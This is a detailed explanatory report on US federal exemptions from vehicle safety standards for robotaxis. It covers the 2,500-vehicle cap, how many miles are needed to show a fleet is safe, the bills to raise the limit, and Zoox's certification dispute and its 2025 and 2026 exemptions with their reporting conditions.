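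Cars that meet the safety standards don't count toward the annual limit, even if they run the same software. Noncompliant vehicles that an established carmaker uses only for testing don't count either, though GM could not have combined that testing with a public ride service. There is no industry-wide limit, so ten companies with one exemption each could together build 25,000 exempt vehicles a year. Tesla certified its Cybercab as compliant, so it does not count those cars toward any limit.

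For a large manufacturer, 2,500 vehicles is only enough for a pilot program. A big assembly plant can build that many within a week. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year and earned $2 on every mile, which is generous because robotaxis drive some distance empty, the fleet would take in $250 million a year before costs, while GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. A company also can't plan a factory around an exemption that may not be renewed.

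However, none of the three petitions failed because of the limit. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Cruise had built hundreds of Origins by November 2023 and told its staff that these were more than enough for the near term. The limit probably had more effect on whether the project was worth continuing than on what GM could do that year.

In return, the limit reduces the number of people exposed if NHTSA, which has to judge new designs on little evidence, makes a mistake. It also keeps exemptions from replacing the standards. A company that wants to build a hundred thousand vehicles has to persuade NHTSA to change the rule for everyone, and GM said in 2018 that it would work on such a change while its exemption lasted.

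### What 2,500 cars can show

At 50,000 miles a year each, 2,500 cars drive 125 million miles. The US death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's estimates. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average traffic would therefore be involved in about 1.5 deaths a year:

125,000,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 1.5

Now suppose the fleet has no deaths at all. How many miles would it need before one could say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below average? If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The fleet has to drive far enough that an average fleet would have had only a 5 percent chance of such luck, so

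n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.000000012 ≈ 250 million miles

That is two years of driving for 2,500 cars. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles. The death rate fell in 2025, and a lower benchmark increases the required mileage. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 272 million miles without a death.

An average fleet would have had a 96 percent chance of covering Cruise's three million miles without a death.

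An exempted fleet of this size can provide just about adequate evidence on deaths, and only if it is very safe. A fleet with half the average death rate would still have a 78 percent chance of at least one death in 250 million miles, and would then need to drive more miles to show that it is safer than average. A single death in the first year would be weak evidence either way, because the chance of at least one that year is 78 percent for an average fleet and 53 percent for a fleet with half the average death rate.

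If a company builds its 5,000 vehicles at a steady pace over two years, the fleet reaches 250 million miles about when the exemption expires, so NHTSA would have to consider renewal just as the evidence came in. The software and the permitted roads would also have changed along the way, so the evidence would not all concern the same thing. The national average is a rough benchmark as well, since it includes rural highways, motorcycles and drunk drivers. A fairer comparison for a city robotaxi would probably have a lower rate, and so require more miles.

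Injury counts would show sooner whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Roughly 75 people are hurt for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, and at that rate a fleet of 2,500 vehicles would injure more than 90 people in a year. If a fleet injured half as many, the difference would be clear within a year, though researchers would have to correct for the minor crashes that human drivers never report.

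The limit restricts how many vehicles a company builds but not how far they drive, so it caps exposure less tightly than it appears to. After two years the company may have 5,000 on the road, and it may keep them there. At 50,000 miles each, they would drive 250 million miles a year, with about three deaths a year at the average death rate per mile. Each renewal could add 2,500 more vehicles a year. NHTSA can restrict speeds, places and hours through the terms of the exemption, and those terms probably reduce the danger more than the limit on numbers does.

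### Bills to raise the limit

Congress first came close to raising the limit in September 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 exempted vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. A Senate committee approved a more cautious bill, the AV START Act, which would have raised the limit in steps to 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Several Democratic senators thought its safety provisions were too weak, and the full Senate never voted on it. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

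The 2026 proposals are larger. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* describes a draft from Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that would raise the limit to 90,000 a year and let exemptions run for five years. On the same assumptions as before, 90,000 cars would drive 4.5 billion miles a year and pass the 250-million-mile mark in about three weeks. A fleet of that size with an average safety record would be involved in 54 deaths a year, and in about 270 after five years of full production. A limit that high would quickly show whether the cars were safe, but only after the company had built the fleet. The stepped limits of 2017 seem better designed for learning, provided that somebody checks the results before each step.

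A separate bill, also called the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), would make the limit matter less. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), it would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles, override state laws on them and allow manufacturers to build vehicles without manual controls. Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, argued that the technology would save lives by reducing human error. An industry group that includes Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pushed for the bill, while unions opposed it.

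The strongest objection came from Brooks (2026), who testified in January for the Center for Auto Safety. He said the draft would let companies deploy vehicles commercially without public notice or even a minimal federal safety evaluation. He also said it would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and let manufacturers hide the details of crashes on public roads. The arithmetic above supports him at least on reporting, because a larger fleet produces useful evidence only if the company has to disclose it.

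A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. The bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell of Michigan, withdrew her name and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). A Waymo car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica the month before, and the collision made the debate more heated, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026).

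In August 2026 PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as in committee, and neither it nor the 90,000 limit appears to have become law by early December. The limit therefore remains at 2,500. A House transportation bill that would set federal rules for driverless trucks cleared its committee in May, but Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, wrote in June that it was unclear whether the committees handling wider legislation on automated vehicles would agree on a bill or take one up before this Congress ends. NHTSA has adopted a faster procedure for exemptions, which Zoox used in 2026.

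## Zoox's self-certification and its demonstration exemption, 2022 to 2025

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, initially claimed that its robotaxi needed no exemption. On June 30, 2022, the company certified that the vehicle met every applicable federal standard and put the required label on the first one. The robotaxi is a rectangular electric car that can drive in either direction and seats up to four passengers facing one another. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA questioned the certification for three years, then ended the dispute by granting an exemption, without ruling on whether the certification had been valid.

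### How Zoox justified the certificate

In September 2022 NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order, a set of questions the company was legally required to answer, asking how it had concluded that its robotaxi complied. Zoox (2022) replied in November that it had classified the robotaxi as a passenger car, listed the standards for passenger cars, and judged which requirements applied to its design. Where a standard seemed to call for equipment that a driver uses, the company considered the standard's safety purpose and how NHTSA had applied its rules to earlier inventions.

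Zoox tested the vehicle against 20 standards exactly as NHTSA's procedures prescribe, and against four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it devised its own method of applying the controls and left the rest of the test unchanged. Braking was presumably one of the three, because the vehicle has no brake pedal.

Some of NHTSA's precedents supported this approach. In December 2020, as it had promised in the Nuro decision, the agency clarified that a careful manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if NHTSA can't test it. The agency had also interpreted old wording loosely to fit new technology. In 1999, the literal text of Standard No. 102 seemed to prohibit a hybrid car whose engine restarts by itself in drive, so NHTSA read the rule as covering only starts by the driver until it could rewrite the text. In 2016, it accepted that a car could apply its own brake to satisfy a standard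 that requires the brake "to be depressed".

These precedents don't fully support Zoox's position. The 2020 notice concerns how a company establishes that a vehicle meets a requirement, but No. 135 requires the foot control itself. In 1999 and 2016 NHTSA interpreted the rules, whereas Zoox relied on its own interpretation. Zoox told the agency its plans in spring 2022 and invited officials to visit, but it did not wait for them to agree.

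Zoox's better argument relied on the statute, which requires a standard to set a minimum level of performance and meet a need for safety. A pedal that nobody will press meets no such need. That is a good reason for NHTSA to change the rule, but a company that acts on it without waiting for the agency is deciding for itself which rules are out of date. AAMVA, the state motor vehicle agencies' association, had raised this concern in its comments on Nuro's petition.

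### The inspection and its eight findings

On March 3, 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation, AQ23001, into the basis for Zoox's certificate. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), officials would look in particular at tests Zoox had designed itself and standards it had judged inapplicable. The investigation covered one vehicle when it opened, and Zoox had certified 64 by the time it closed.

Three NHTSA employees inspected Zoox's vehicle at a company facility in Las Vegas in 2024. Their report, which NHTSA sent to Zoox that December, listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The vehicle had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers, and its windshields were not made of the required type of glass. The missing steering wheel was not a violation, because NHTSA had changed the relevant standards in 2022. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington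 Post obtained it from state regulators through public records requests, and the story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

Zoox said that its recent talks with NHTSA concerned mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot brake, which make sense only for a human driver. The list left out the glass, which is the most damaging finding because Zoox's argument about driver's equipment doesn't apply to it. A windshield protects passengers no matter who is driving, and Zoox's vehicle, unlike Nuro's, carries them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called the finding "a big screwup" and said it raised the question of what crash tests might reveal. Zoox had told NHTSA that it completed physical tests for all applicable standards, partly at laboratories the agency also uses.

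Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, noted that the findings did not address whether the software could drive safely. The inspectors had no standard for measuring that.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". The strategy let Zoox keep operating under its own certification while NHTSA's review was unfinished. California requires automated vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley could not see how the state could let Zoox continue without an exemption. The state's motor vehicle department replied that the federal review was still open, and Nevada's department took no action either. Waymo, by contrast, had kept human controls in its cars, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave federal law as the reason.

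NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, described Zoox as "an outlier in the industry" for not seeking an available exemption. The criticism seems fair about the pedal and the glass, but it overstates how available an exemption was. In June 2022 the general exemption was the only one open to an American-built robotaxi that carried the public. Ford and GM had already applied for it, and neither ever received a decision.

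### Special exemptions for vehicles built in the United States

On April 24, 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a way to resolve the dispute by announcing that it would accept requests for special exemptions for American-built vehicles as well as imports. The statute did not mention where a vehicle was built, so NHTSA decided it could rule on domestic requests case by case without new regulations. In July 2026 it was still working on a proposed rule for the procedure.

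The import program had already granted many exemptions, but they averaged little more than one vehicle per project, while Zoox wanted to cover the fleet of a ride service. The program had exempted 347 automated vehicles by the end of 2024 and about 460 by the end of 2025. According to NHTSA, more than 40 applicants had used it in more than 130 cities.

Zoox applied for an exemption on June 5, 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), it still defended its certificate as based on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It suggested that NHTSA could settle any ambiguity by interpreting the standards, but understood that the agency saw an exemption as the only option. Zoox also said it understood that it would keep operating while NHTSA considered the request, and that approval would resolve the investigation.

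NHTSA approved the request on August 4, after 60 days, and closed the investigation the same day. It was the first such exemption for vehicles built in the United States. NHTSA could move much faster than it had on GM's and Ford's petitions mainly because a special exemption requires neither public comment nor a finding of equivalent safety. In the Nuro decision, the agency had explained why each waiver was safe. The published text of the Zoox letter contains no such analysis and no mention of the windshield glass.

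The closing summary records no final ruling on the eight apparent violations, and no recall or penalty. Zoox had stopped using certain 2023 vehicles on public roads, and the exemption covered the rest. The outcome did not settle whether a company may certify a car without a brake pedal, and Tesla later made a similar claim of compliance for its Cybercab.

### What the letter allowed

In the exemption letter, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions and an expiry date of August 4, 2026. The agency could also change, suspend or revoke the exemption at its discretion.

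The exemption applied only to vehicles on an attached list. Zoox needed separate permission for any other vehicle, even of the same model. NHTSA withheld the list from the public because Zoox claimed it was confidential.

Zoox could carry members of the public but could not charge them fares. In its request, the company had noted that the statute does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, but had also said it would take no fares through its app. The ban on fares limited Zoox's business more than it reduced risk, since a free ride is as risky as a paid one. To charge for rides, Zoox needed the general exemption that NHTSA granted in 2026.

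The vehicles could use only approved roads, with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, California (where Zoox is based), and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada (which includes Las Vegas). Zoox needed NHTSA's permission to change its routes, its operating conditions or what the vehicles could do, and had to give the agency at least 45 days to answer. The letter already allowed any later software version with at least the same level of driving functionality, but a vehicle can keep every function after an update and still drive worse.

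At first Zoox could operate no more than 50 of the vehicles at a time. To lift this limit it had to submit a report on one full month of operation, provide a set of metrics for August, and meet NHTSA and reasonably consider its feedback. The published text sets no crash rate or other score that the fleet had to achieve, and one month of driving could not have supported one. Suppose 50 cars each drove at a pace of 50,000 miles a year, as in the earlier example. They would cover about 208,000 miles in a month. At the national rate of roughly 75 people hurt per 100 million miles, the expected number of injuries is

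208,000 × 75 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.16

so a fleet exactly as dangerous as average traffic would have about an 86 percent chance of injuring nobody. The first stage could show whether vehicles got stuck or lost their connection, but it could say almost nothing about whether they crashed less than people do.

While any vehicle was running, a trained remote assistant had to be on duty, attentive, and ready to make it stop, stay stopped or pull over. How well this works depends on how many vehicles each assistant watches. The published conditions don't include that number, though NHTSA redacted one condition entirely and parts of others. Remote driving was allowed only for short tasks such as recovering a stranded vehicle. Zoox also had to keep field staff available to go to any vehicle and move it out of the way, which addresses San Francisco's complaint about driverless cars blocking its streets.

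The weather limits covered heavy rain, snow, sleet, hail, and heavy fog, haze or smoke. They also covered winds above 25 mph and roads that were flooded, icy, or hidden under snow, sand or leaves. Only the wind limit was numerical, so Zoox had to judge what counted as heavy rain. A vehicle could depart from these limits, or from its route, for as long as it needed to react safely to a sudden emergency.

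Zoox had to label each vehicle, inside and out, as exempt from safety standards. Another label inside had to identify it as a demonstration vehicle and tell riders to fasten their seat belts. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards, including its own certification. It also had to tell riders about the exemption before they boarded. This matters because someone who reads a label inside has already chosen to ride. Children under 8 could not ride, and those aged 8 to 17 needed an adult with them.

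When the permission ended, Zoox had 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles, or to certify that it would keep them off public roads. By contrast, vehicles under a general exemption may stay in service after the exemption expires. The stricter requirement gives NHTSA more leverage, since a company whose whole fleet must leave the road on a fixed date has a strong reason to keep the agency satisfied.

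### What Zoox had to report

The letter required Zoox to promptly report events that posed a safety risk, and to report less serious signs of trouble by the 15th of each month.

| Event | Deadline | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, or contact that risks damage or injury | 1 business day | Repeated collisions, including minor bumps | Near misses, unless Zoox judges that the vehicle posed a risk |
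| Any injury | 1 business day | Harm without a collision, such as a passenger who falls when the car brakes | Injuries that nobody tells Zoox about |
| Traffic citation | 5 business days | Illegal driving that police acted on | Violations without a ticket |
| Vehicle that outsiders must recover from a traffic lane, or that is stuck in one for over 2 minutes without outside help | 5 business days | Blocked streets | Shorter stops, however frequent |
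| Unexpected lane departure | 5 business days | Errors in steering or route planning | Poor positioning within the lane |
| Unplanned disengagement of the software, or system failure | Monthly | Situations the software can't handle | Mistakes the software makes while it stays engaged |
| Unplanned human input, on board or remote | Monthly | How much the service depends on people | Times when the software needed help but did not ask |
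| Attempt to reach a minimal risk condition | Monthly | Faults that force a vehicle to give up its trip | Times when it should have stopped but kept going |
| Lost connection for over 15 seconds | Monthly | Places where a remote assistant could not intervene | Shorter dropouts |
| Braking or acceleration above 0.5 g | Monthly | Late or needless hard braking | Failure to brake, and swerving |

Some of the thresholds are generous. A car at 45 mph travels about 990 feet in 15 seconds, and the attentive assistant whom the letter requires can do nothing during that time. Braking at 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, slows a car by about 11 mph every second. Standard No. 135 requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters, which averages about 0.56 g, so a stop must be nearly as hard as the one in the brake test to meet the threshold. If 95 percent of the vehicle's or the software's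 maximum braking is lower than 0.5 g, the lower figure applies. The rule covers only forward and backward forces, whereas Nuro also had to report sudden swerves.

The count of human inputs is useful, but a drop could mean either that the software has improved or that its threshold for requesting help has risen. To tell which, NHTSA would have to check whether hard braking, lane departures and crashes rose as requests for help fell. It could do so with Zoox because the company also had to report each vehicle's mileage every month, which let the agency calculate rates per mile.

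Zoox had to keep video of every event in the monthly report for at least four months and hand it over on request. The video had to show the views ahead and behind, with the date and time, at no less than 640 by 480 pixels and 15 frames a second. At 25 mph a vehicle moves about two and a half feet between frames, so the video is good enough to follow most events. Side views were optional, so a cyclist riding alongside might not appear.

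The requirements were stricter for crashes and injuries. Zoox had to send video of the whole event without waiting for a request, and list the recordings that show how the software interpreted the scene. Those recordings matter because ordinary video can show that a car braked for no visible reason, but not what the software had detected, correctly or not. Zoox did not have to preserve that evidence for a hard stop without a crash or injury.

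All of these reports depend on Zoox to notice an event and classify it correctly. NHTSA had some means of checking them: it could inspect the vehicles at any time, and Zoox had five business days to send it copies of safety reports made to state and local permitting authorities, which would help officials spot a discrepancy.

### How the Standing General Order compares

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires about a hundred named companies to report certain crashes if their system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Zoox had to meet both sets of duties.

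| For automated driving systems | Order before June 2025 | Order since June 2025 | Zoox's exemption letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to a hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 1 day, with an update within 10 | 5 days | 1 business day |
| Air bag deployment or tow-away only | 5 days | 5 days | 1 business day |
| Lesser crash | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, for some crashes | 1 business day |
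| Trouble without a crash | No report | No report | 5 business days or monthly (1 business day if someone is hurt) |
| Mileage | No report | No report | Monthly, for each vehicle |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Not required |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains why the reporting deadline moved from one day to five. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call every weekend and holiday, while NHTSA often did not follow up on a report for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a serious crash. That is a sensible reason to relax the deadline for companies that call, but Cruise's behavior in 2023 showed that NHTSA can't always count on a full account.

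The change for lesser crashes may lose more information. The order now exempts a crash that causes no more than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit the automated one. A series of minor rear-end crashes would be an early sign that an automated car brakes for no good reason, even though the other driver is usually at fault in such crashes. Zoox still had to report them under the conditions in its letter, but companies without such conditions did not.

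NHTSA's figures leave the size of the reporting burden uncertain. The 517 crashes involving automated systems reported from mid-June through December 2025 work out to about 950 a year, but the agency's 2026 planning estimate was 5,425 reports a year. Either NHTSA expects fleets to grow very quickly or the estimate is far too high.

The published data also need careful handling. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies don't have to verify a report before filing it or disclose how many vehicles they operate. Makers of driver-assistance systems often learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Robotaxi operators usually know at once, so their counts are more complete and can look worse for that reason. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three of the most useful items for working out why a crash occurred: the software version, whether the vehicle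 was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened.

### The recalls that followed

The order can lead to a repair, as it did at Zoox in 2024. On April 24, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas ran into the back of a Zoox test car after its software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. Four days later, a motorcyclist in San Francisco hit another Zoox test car. Both cars were conventional vehicles fitted with Zoox's system, and both had safety drivers. Zoox reported the crashes under the order, and NHTSA opened an investigation based on those reports. Zoox recalled the software and had updated every affected vehicle by November 7. NHTSA then closed the case, partly because Zoox's data indicated that the update had resolved the problem. The exemption letter would not have covered these cars, because it applies only to the robotaxis on its list.

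More recalls followed, one of which NHTSA acknowledged in a May letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025). Another that spring covered 270 Zoox vehicles, including test cars, and concerned how they behaved when stopped or about to move off. A later recall covered software in use from March to December 2025, which includes the first four months of the exemption. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), some vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The exemption letter required Zoox to report unexpected lane departures whether or not a crash followed, whereas the Standing General Order would have required a report only after a crash.

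These recalls all concerned how the software drove the vehicles. NHTSA had authority over defects in the vehicles both before and after the exemption, so Zoox had to fix its software regardless of the dispute over the missing pedal and mirrors.

In July 2026, Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reported another software recall, covering all 105 Zoox vehicles on public roads, after a robotaxi had trouble getting through heavy smoke. The 2025 letter had prohibited driving in heavy smoke. Such a limit works only if the software or a remote assistant recognizes the smoke in time to keep the vehicle out.

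## Zoox's commercial exemption, 2026

Zoox's demonstration exemption let the company carry passengers but not charge them. Zoox applied for a general exemption, so that it could collect fares, on August 22, 2025, 18 days after receiving the first one. NHTSA announced its approval on July 30, 2026, and the exemption runs from the next day until July 31, 2028. Zoox may build up to 2,500 robotaxis in each of the two years and operate them commercially. Carrier Management reported that Zoox may not sell any to the public. NHTSA had granted only one earlier general exemption for an automated vehicle, to Nuro, whose vehicle carried no people.

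Zoox applied only on the ground of equivalent overall safety, so NHTSA had to find that its robotaxi was at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets every standard. Nuro had also used the low-emission ground, which allows some loss of safety. Zoox could presumably have done the same, since its robotaxi is also electric.

### The eight standards

NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards in its grant notice. Its inspectors had also found faults under eight standards in 2024, and the faults known from their report all fall under the waived standards.

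For three of the eight, the missing part is less obvious from the standard's title. GM's similar request for the Cruise Origin concerned the light switches in No. 108. NHTSA says its planned revisions to Nos. 201 and 208 concern "sun visors and warning labels", and Zoox probably needed relief from those requirements too.

| Standard | What the robotaxi lacks | What it has instead | What equal safety depends on |
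|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting | A windshield defogger | Sensors on the body | Keeping the sensors clear |
| No. 104, wiping and washing | Windshield wipers | Sensors on the body | Keeping the sensors clear |
| No. 108, lights | Probably switches that a driver works by hand | Software that works the lights | Using the right lights at the right time |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors | Sensors facing both directions of travel | Covering at least the area a driver would see |
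| No. 135, brakes | A foot pedal | Braking commanded by software | Stopping distance |
| No. 201, interior impact | Probably sun visors | Nothing, since nobody drives into the sun | Leaving nothing hard where the visor would be |
| No. 205, glass | Windshields of the required type | Another type of glass | How the glass behaves when something hits it |
| No. 208, crash protection | Probably an air-bag warning in the prescribed place | A label elsewhere | Whether passengers see the warning |

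Standards Nos. 103, 104 and 111 cover equipment that helps a driver see, and most of the Nuro reasoning applies here too. The robotaxi may have better rear visibility than a conventional car. A driver sees less when reversing than when going forward, which is why No. 111 requires a backup camera. Zoox's vehicle can drive in either direction, so it can have equally good sensors at both ends.

The brake standard provides the best measure of the robotaxi's performance. The vehicle has no brake pedal, but testers can measure its stopping distance from the moment the software commands the brakes and compare that with the legal limit. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". That claim is easy to interpret for brakes but means less for mirrors and defoggers, which have no counterpart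 on the robotaxi to test.

Nos. 201 and 208 seem to be linked, because No. 201 requires padded sun visors at the front outer seats and No. 208 requires the air-bag warning to appear on the visor. A car without visors can therefore break both. The visor mostly helps a driver, but the warning is for passengers, particularly those traveling with small children, who can be killed by an inflating air bag. Zoox's application includes its own air-bag label, so the waiver probably concerns only where the label goes.

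Of the eight exemptions, the one for glass is the hardest to justify by the absence of a driver. No. 205 exists partly so that drivers can see out, but also to reduce injuries when people hit the glass and to keep them from being thrown through it. Zoox's passengers face one another, so each row sits with its back to the nearer windshield, and in a frontal crash nobody is thrown forward into glass directly ahead. This seating doesn't address the risk to a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt, or the risk of an object coming through the windshield from outside. Test results would address these risks better than an argument about drivers, but Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of its application, and the public docket holds only redacted versions.

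### What "at least as safe" leaves out

All of these comparisons concern equipment. NHTSA decided that the software's ability to detect pedestrians could not count in the safety finding. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the grant notice, in which NHTSA noted that no performance requirements exist for software that replaces a human driver and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. In the Nuro decision, NHTSA had left open whether it would consider the software if a company sought relief from many more standards. Zoox sought relief from eight, including the brake standard, and NHTSA still declined to consider the software.

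The brake test doesn't measure whether the software recognizes a hazard in time. Suppose the robotaxi stops from 100 km/h in 65 meters after the software commands the brakes, within the 70-meter limit. At that speed it covers about 28 meters every second, so if the software recognizes a person in the road one second late, the car needs about 93 meters to stop. If the software never recognizes the person, the stopping distance doesn't matter. The car passes the standard in all three cases. A conventional car with an inattentive driver would also pass, but the state has at least tested that driver.

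One can write the expected harm per mile as

H = c × s

where c is the number of crashes per mile and s is the average harm in a crash. Removing a windshield of the required type could raise s. Removing a mirror could raise c, but only if someone was using it. Now imagine a robotaxi whose body makes crashes 10 percent less harmful than usual, while its software crashes twice as often as a typical driver. Compared with a compliant copy running the same software, its harm per mile is 0.9 times as high, and it passes. Compared with ordinary cars and their drivers, the figure is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and it fails badly.

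The statute doesn't clearly settle whether to compare an exempted vehicle with the cars people actually drive or with a hypothetical compliant copy of itself. It requires an overall safety level at least equal to that of "nonexempt vehicles", and the plural could mean the cars people drive. NHTSA's grant notice uses the singular, "a vehicle that complies with all applicable FMVSS", which better fits a hypothetical copy.

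There are good practical reasons for NHTSA's narrower reading. As with Nuro, refusing the exemption would not have kept the software off the road, since Zoox also runs it in conventional test cars. Zoox would also have found it very hard to pass a comparison with human drivers in advance. In July 2026 it had 105 vehicles on public roads. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 5.25 million miles, and at the national rate about four people would be hurt. Only a year with no injuries would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the fleet was safer than average. A fleet twice as safe as average would have about a one-in-seven chance of such a year. Zoox's test cars add miles, but their safety drivers prevent some of the crashes that the comparison would need to count.

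Even on its own terms, the narrow comparison misses one difference. A police officer can in principle get into a robotaxi with a steering wheel and move it, but nobody can do that with Zoox's vehicle, so the missing controls matter at a fire or crash scene however good the software is. Zoox filed an emergency response guide, a rescue sheet and first-responder training material with its application, which suggests that the company and NHTSA both took the problem seriously. Still, a vehicle that firefighters need training to handle isn't obviously equivalent to one they already know how to push or drive.

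NHTSA must also find that an exemption serves the public interest, and it considers the driving software as part of that decision. Under its interim guidance, it may attach terms to ensure that the exemption does so. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists what the guidance asks applicants to supply: a safety case, a record of earlier testing, limits on how hard the system may steer and brake, and an account of how it handles emergencies. NHTSA can therefore learn a lot about the driving before it decides, but it has not published a score that the driving must reach, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would have led it to refuse. Morrison told Reuters that the agency still wanted to be sure the software would drive properly. NHTSA checks this mainly after granting the exemption, through the operating conditions and its power over defects.

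### What the commenters wanted

The main safety objection was a lack of evidence. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) quotes Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, as saying of Zoox's application that "there really was no data behind the promises". The group's president, Cathy Chase, told Axios that regulators seemed to be favoring mass deployment although "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". NHTSA's passage on its limited authority works as a rather unsatisfying reply. If driving performance can't count in the safety finding, a lack of data on it can't defeat the finding either.

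Advocates had similarly asked whether Nuro's R2X would brake for an object behind it. The objection is stronger for a vehicle that carries people and has a top speed of 75 mph.

Supporters mostly cited the potential benefits of automated vehicles in general. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that wide use of automated passenger cars could prevent 1,442,000 accidents and 12,000 deaths a year. The estimate comes from a study that the Chamber published, and it concerns a national fleet. Zoox's exemption covers 5,000 vehicles. Even a perfect fleet of that size would prevent only about three deaths a year, the number expected with an average safety record. The exemption's direct safety benefit is therefore small, and the case for it depends more on what NHTSA and Zoox can learn.

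More specifically, Crenshaw argued that features meant for human drivers could interfere with the software. Ford had similarly claimed that working controls within reach of passengers are dangerous. The argument is persuasive for a brake pedal, which a passenger might step on, but hardly applies to a wiper or a type of glass. The Chamber also wanted NHTSA to weigh competition with China, which doesn't affect whether the robotaxi is as safe as other cars but could count toward the public interest.

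The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, and the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, also wrote in support. So did the American Council of the Blind (2026), whose members can't drive and would benefit directly from driverless cars. A conventional car with the same software would also serve blind passengers, so for them the case for the exemption depends more on how many robotaxis it would add, and how soon, than on removing the pedals.

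### An exemption with changeable terms

Zoox's exemption uses the arrangement NHTSA announced in June 2025. The grant notice contains a permanent oversight condition, and an operational authorization contains the current operating rules. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant. When Zoox wants to enter a new area or change what its vehicles can do, it asks for a modified authorization. NHTSA can also tighten the rules if safety problems appear. Morrison said the agency would adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave and could withdraw the exemption over major safety issues.

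NHTSA gave up fixed terms because they suit a growing service badly and take officials a long time to write.

Fixed terms can also be too loose. Nuro's exemption, for example, set no limits on cities, hours or weather. If NHTSA can revise an authorization, it can start with narrow permissions and expand them later. Its 2025 letter to Zoox already took this approach, limiting the first stage to 50 vehicles and requiring permission for later stages.

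The weakness of this process is that the applicant has more say over the conditions than the public does. According to NHTSA's interim guidance, officials discuss the conditions with the applicant before granting an exemption, and aim for terms that put safety first "while not unduly burdening the applicant". NHTSA invited public comment on possible terms in March 2026 but proposed none in its Federal Register notice, saying only that it would consider whether to set terms and what they should be. When it asked for comments on the Cruise Origin in 2022, it set out reporting terms that people could criticize.

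The difference grows after the grant. If someone applies to modify or end the exemption, NHTSA publishes a notice in the Federal Register. A change to the authorization only has to appear in the docket, so residents of the next city on Zoox's list would see it only if they knew to look there. Zoox's 2025 letter limited the vehicle to roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, but it can reach 75 mph. At that speed it carries nearly 2.8 times as much kinetic energy as at 45 mph, so permission to use freeways would change the risk more than many of the waivers on which NHTSA did ask for comments. A two-week comment period for new cities and higher speeds would be a small burden, and NHTSA could skip it for urgent restrictions.

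### The first conditions

The law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describes the conditions of the grant. Many carry over from the 2025 letter, including the ban on driving in bad weather. Carrier Management's report lists a few others.

| Subject | Demonstration exemption, 2025 | Commercial exemption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | None | Allowed, if state and local authorities agree |
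| Number of vehicles | Listed vehicles only, with 50 operating at first | Up to 2,500 built each year |
| Remote assistants | Trained and on duty whenever a vehicle runs | Trained and available at all times, and located in the United States |
| Children | Nobody under 8; ages 8 to 17 with an adult | Nobody under 8 without an adult |
| Lane departures and traffic citations | Report within 5 business days | Report monthly |
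| New versions | Later software allowed if it keeps at least the same functionality | Tell NHTSA about milestone releases of software and hardware |
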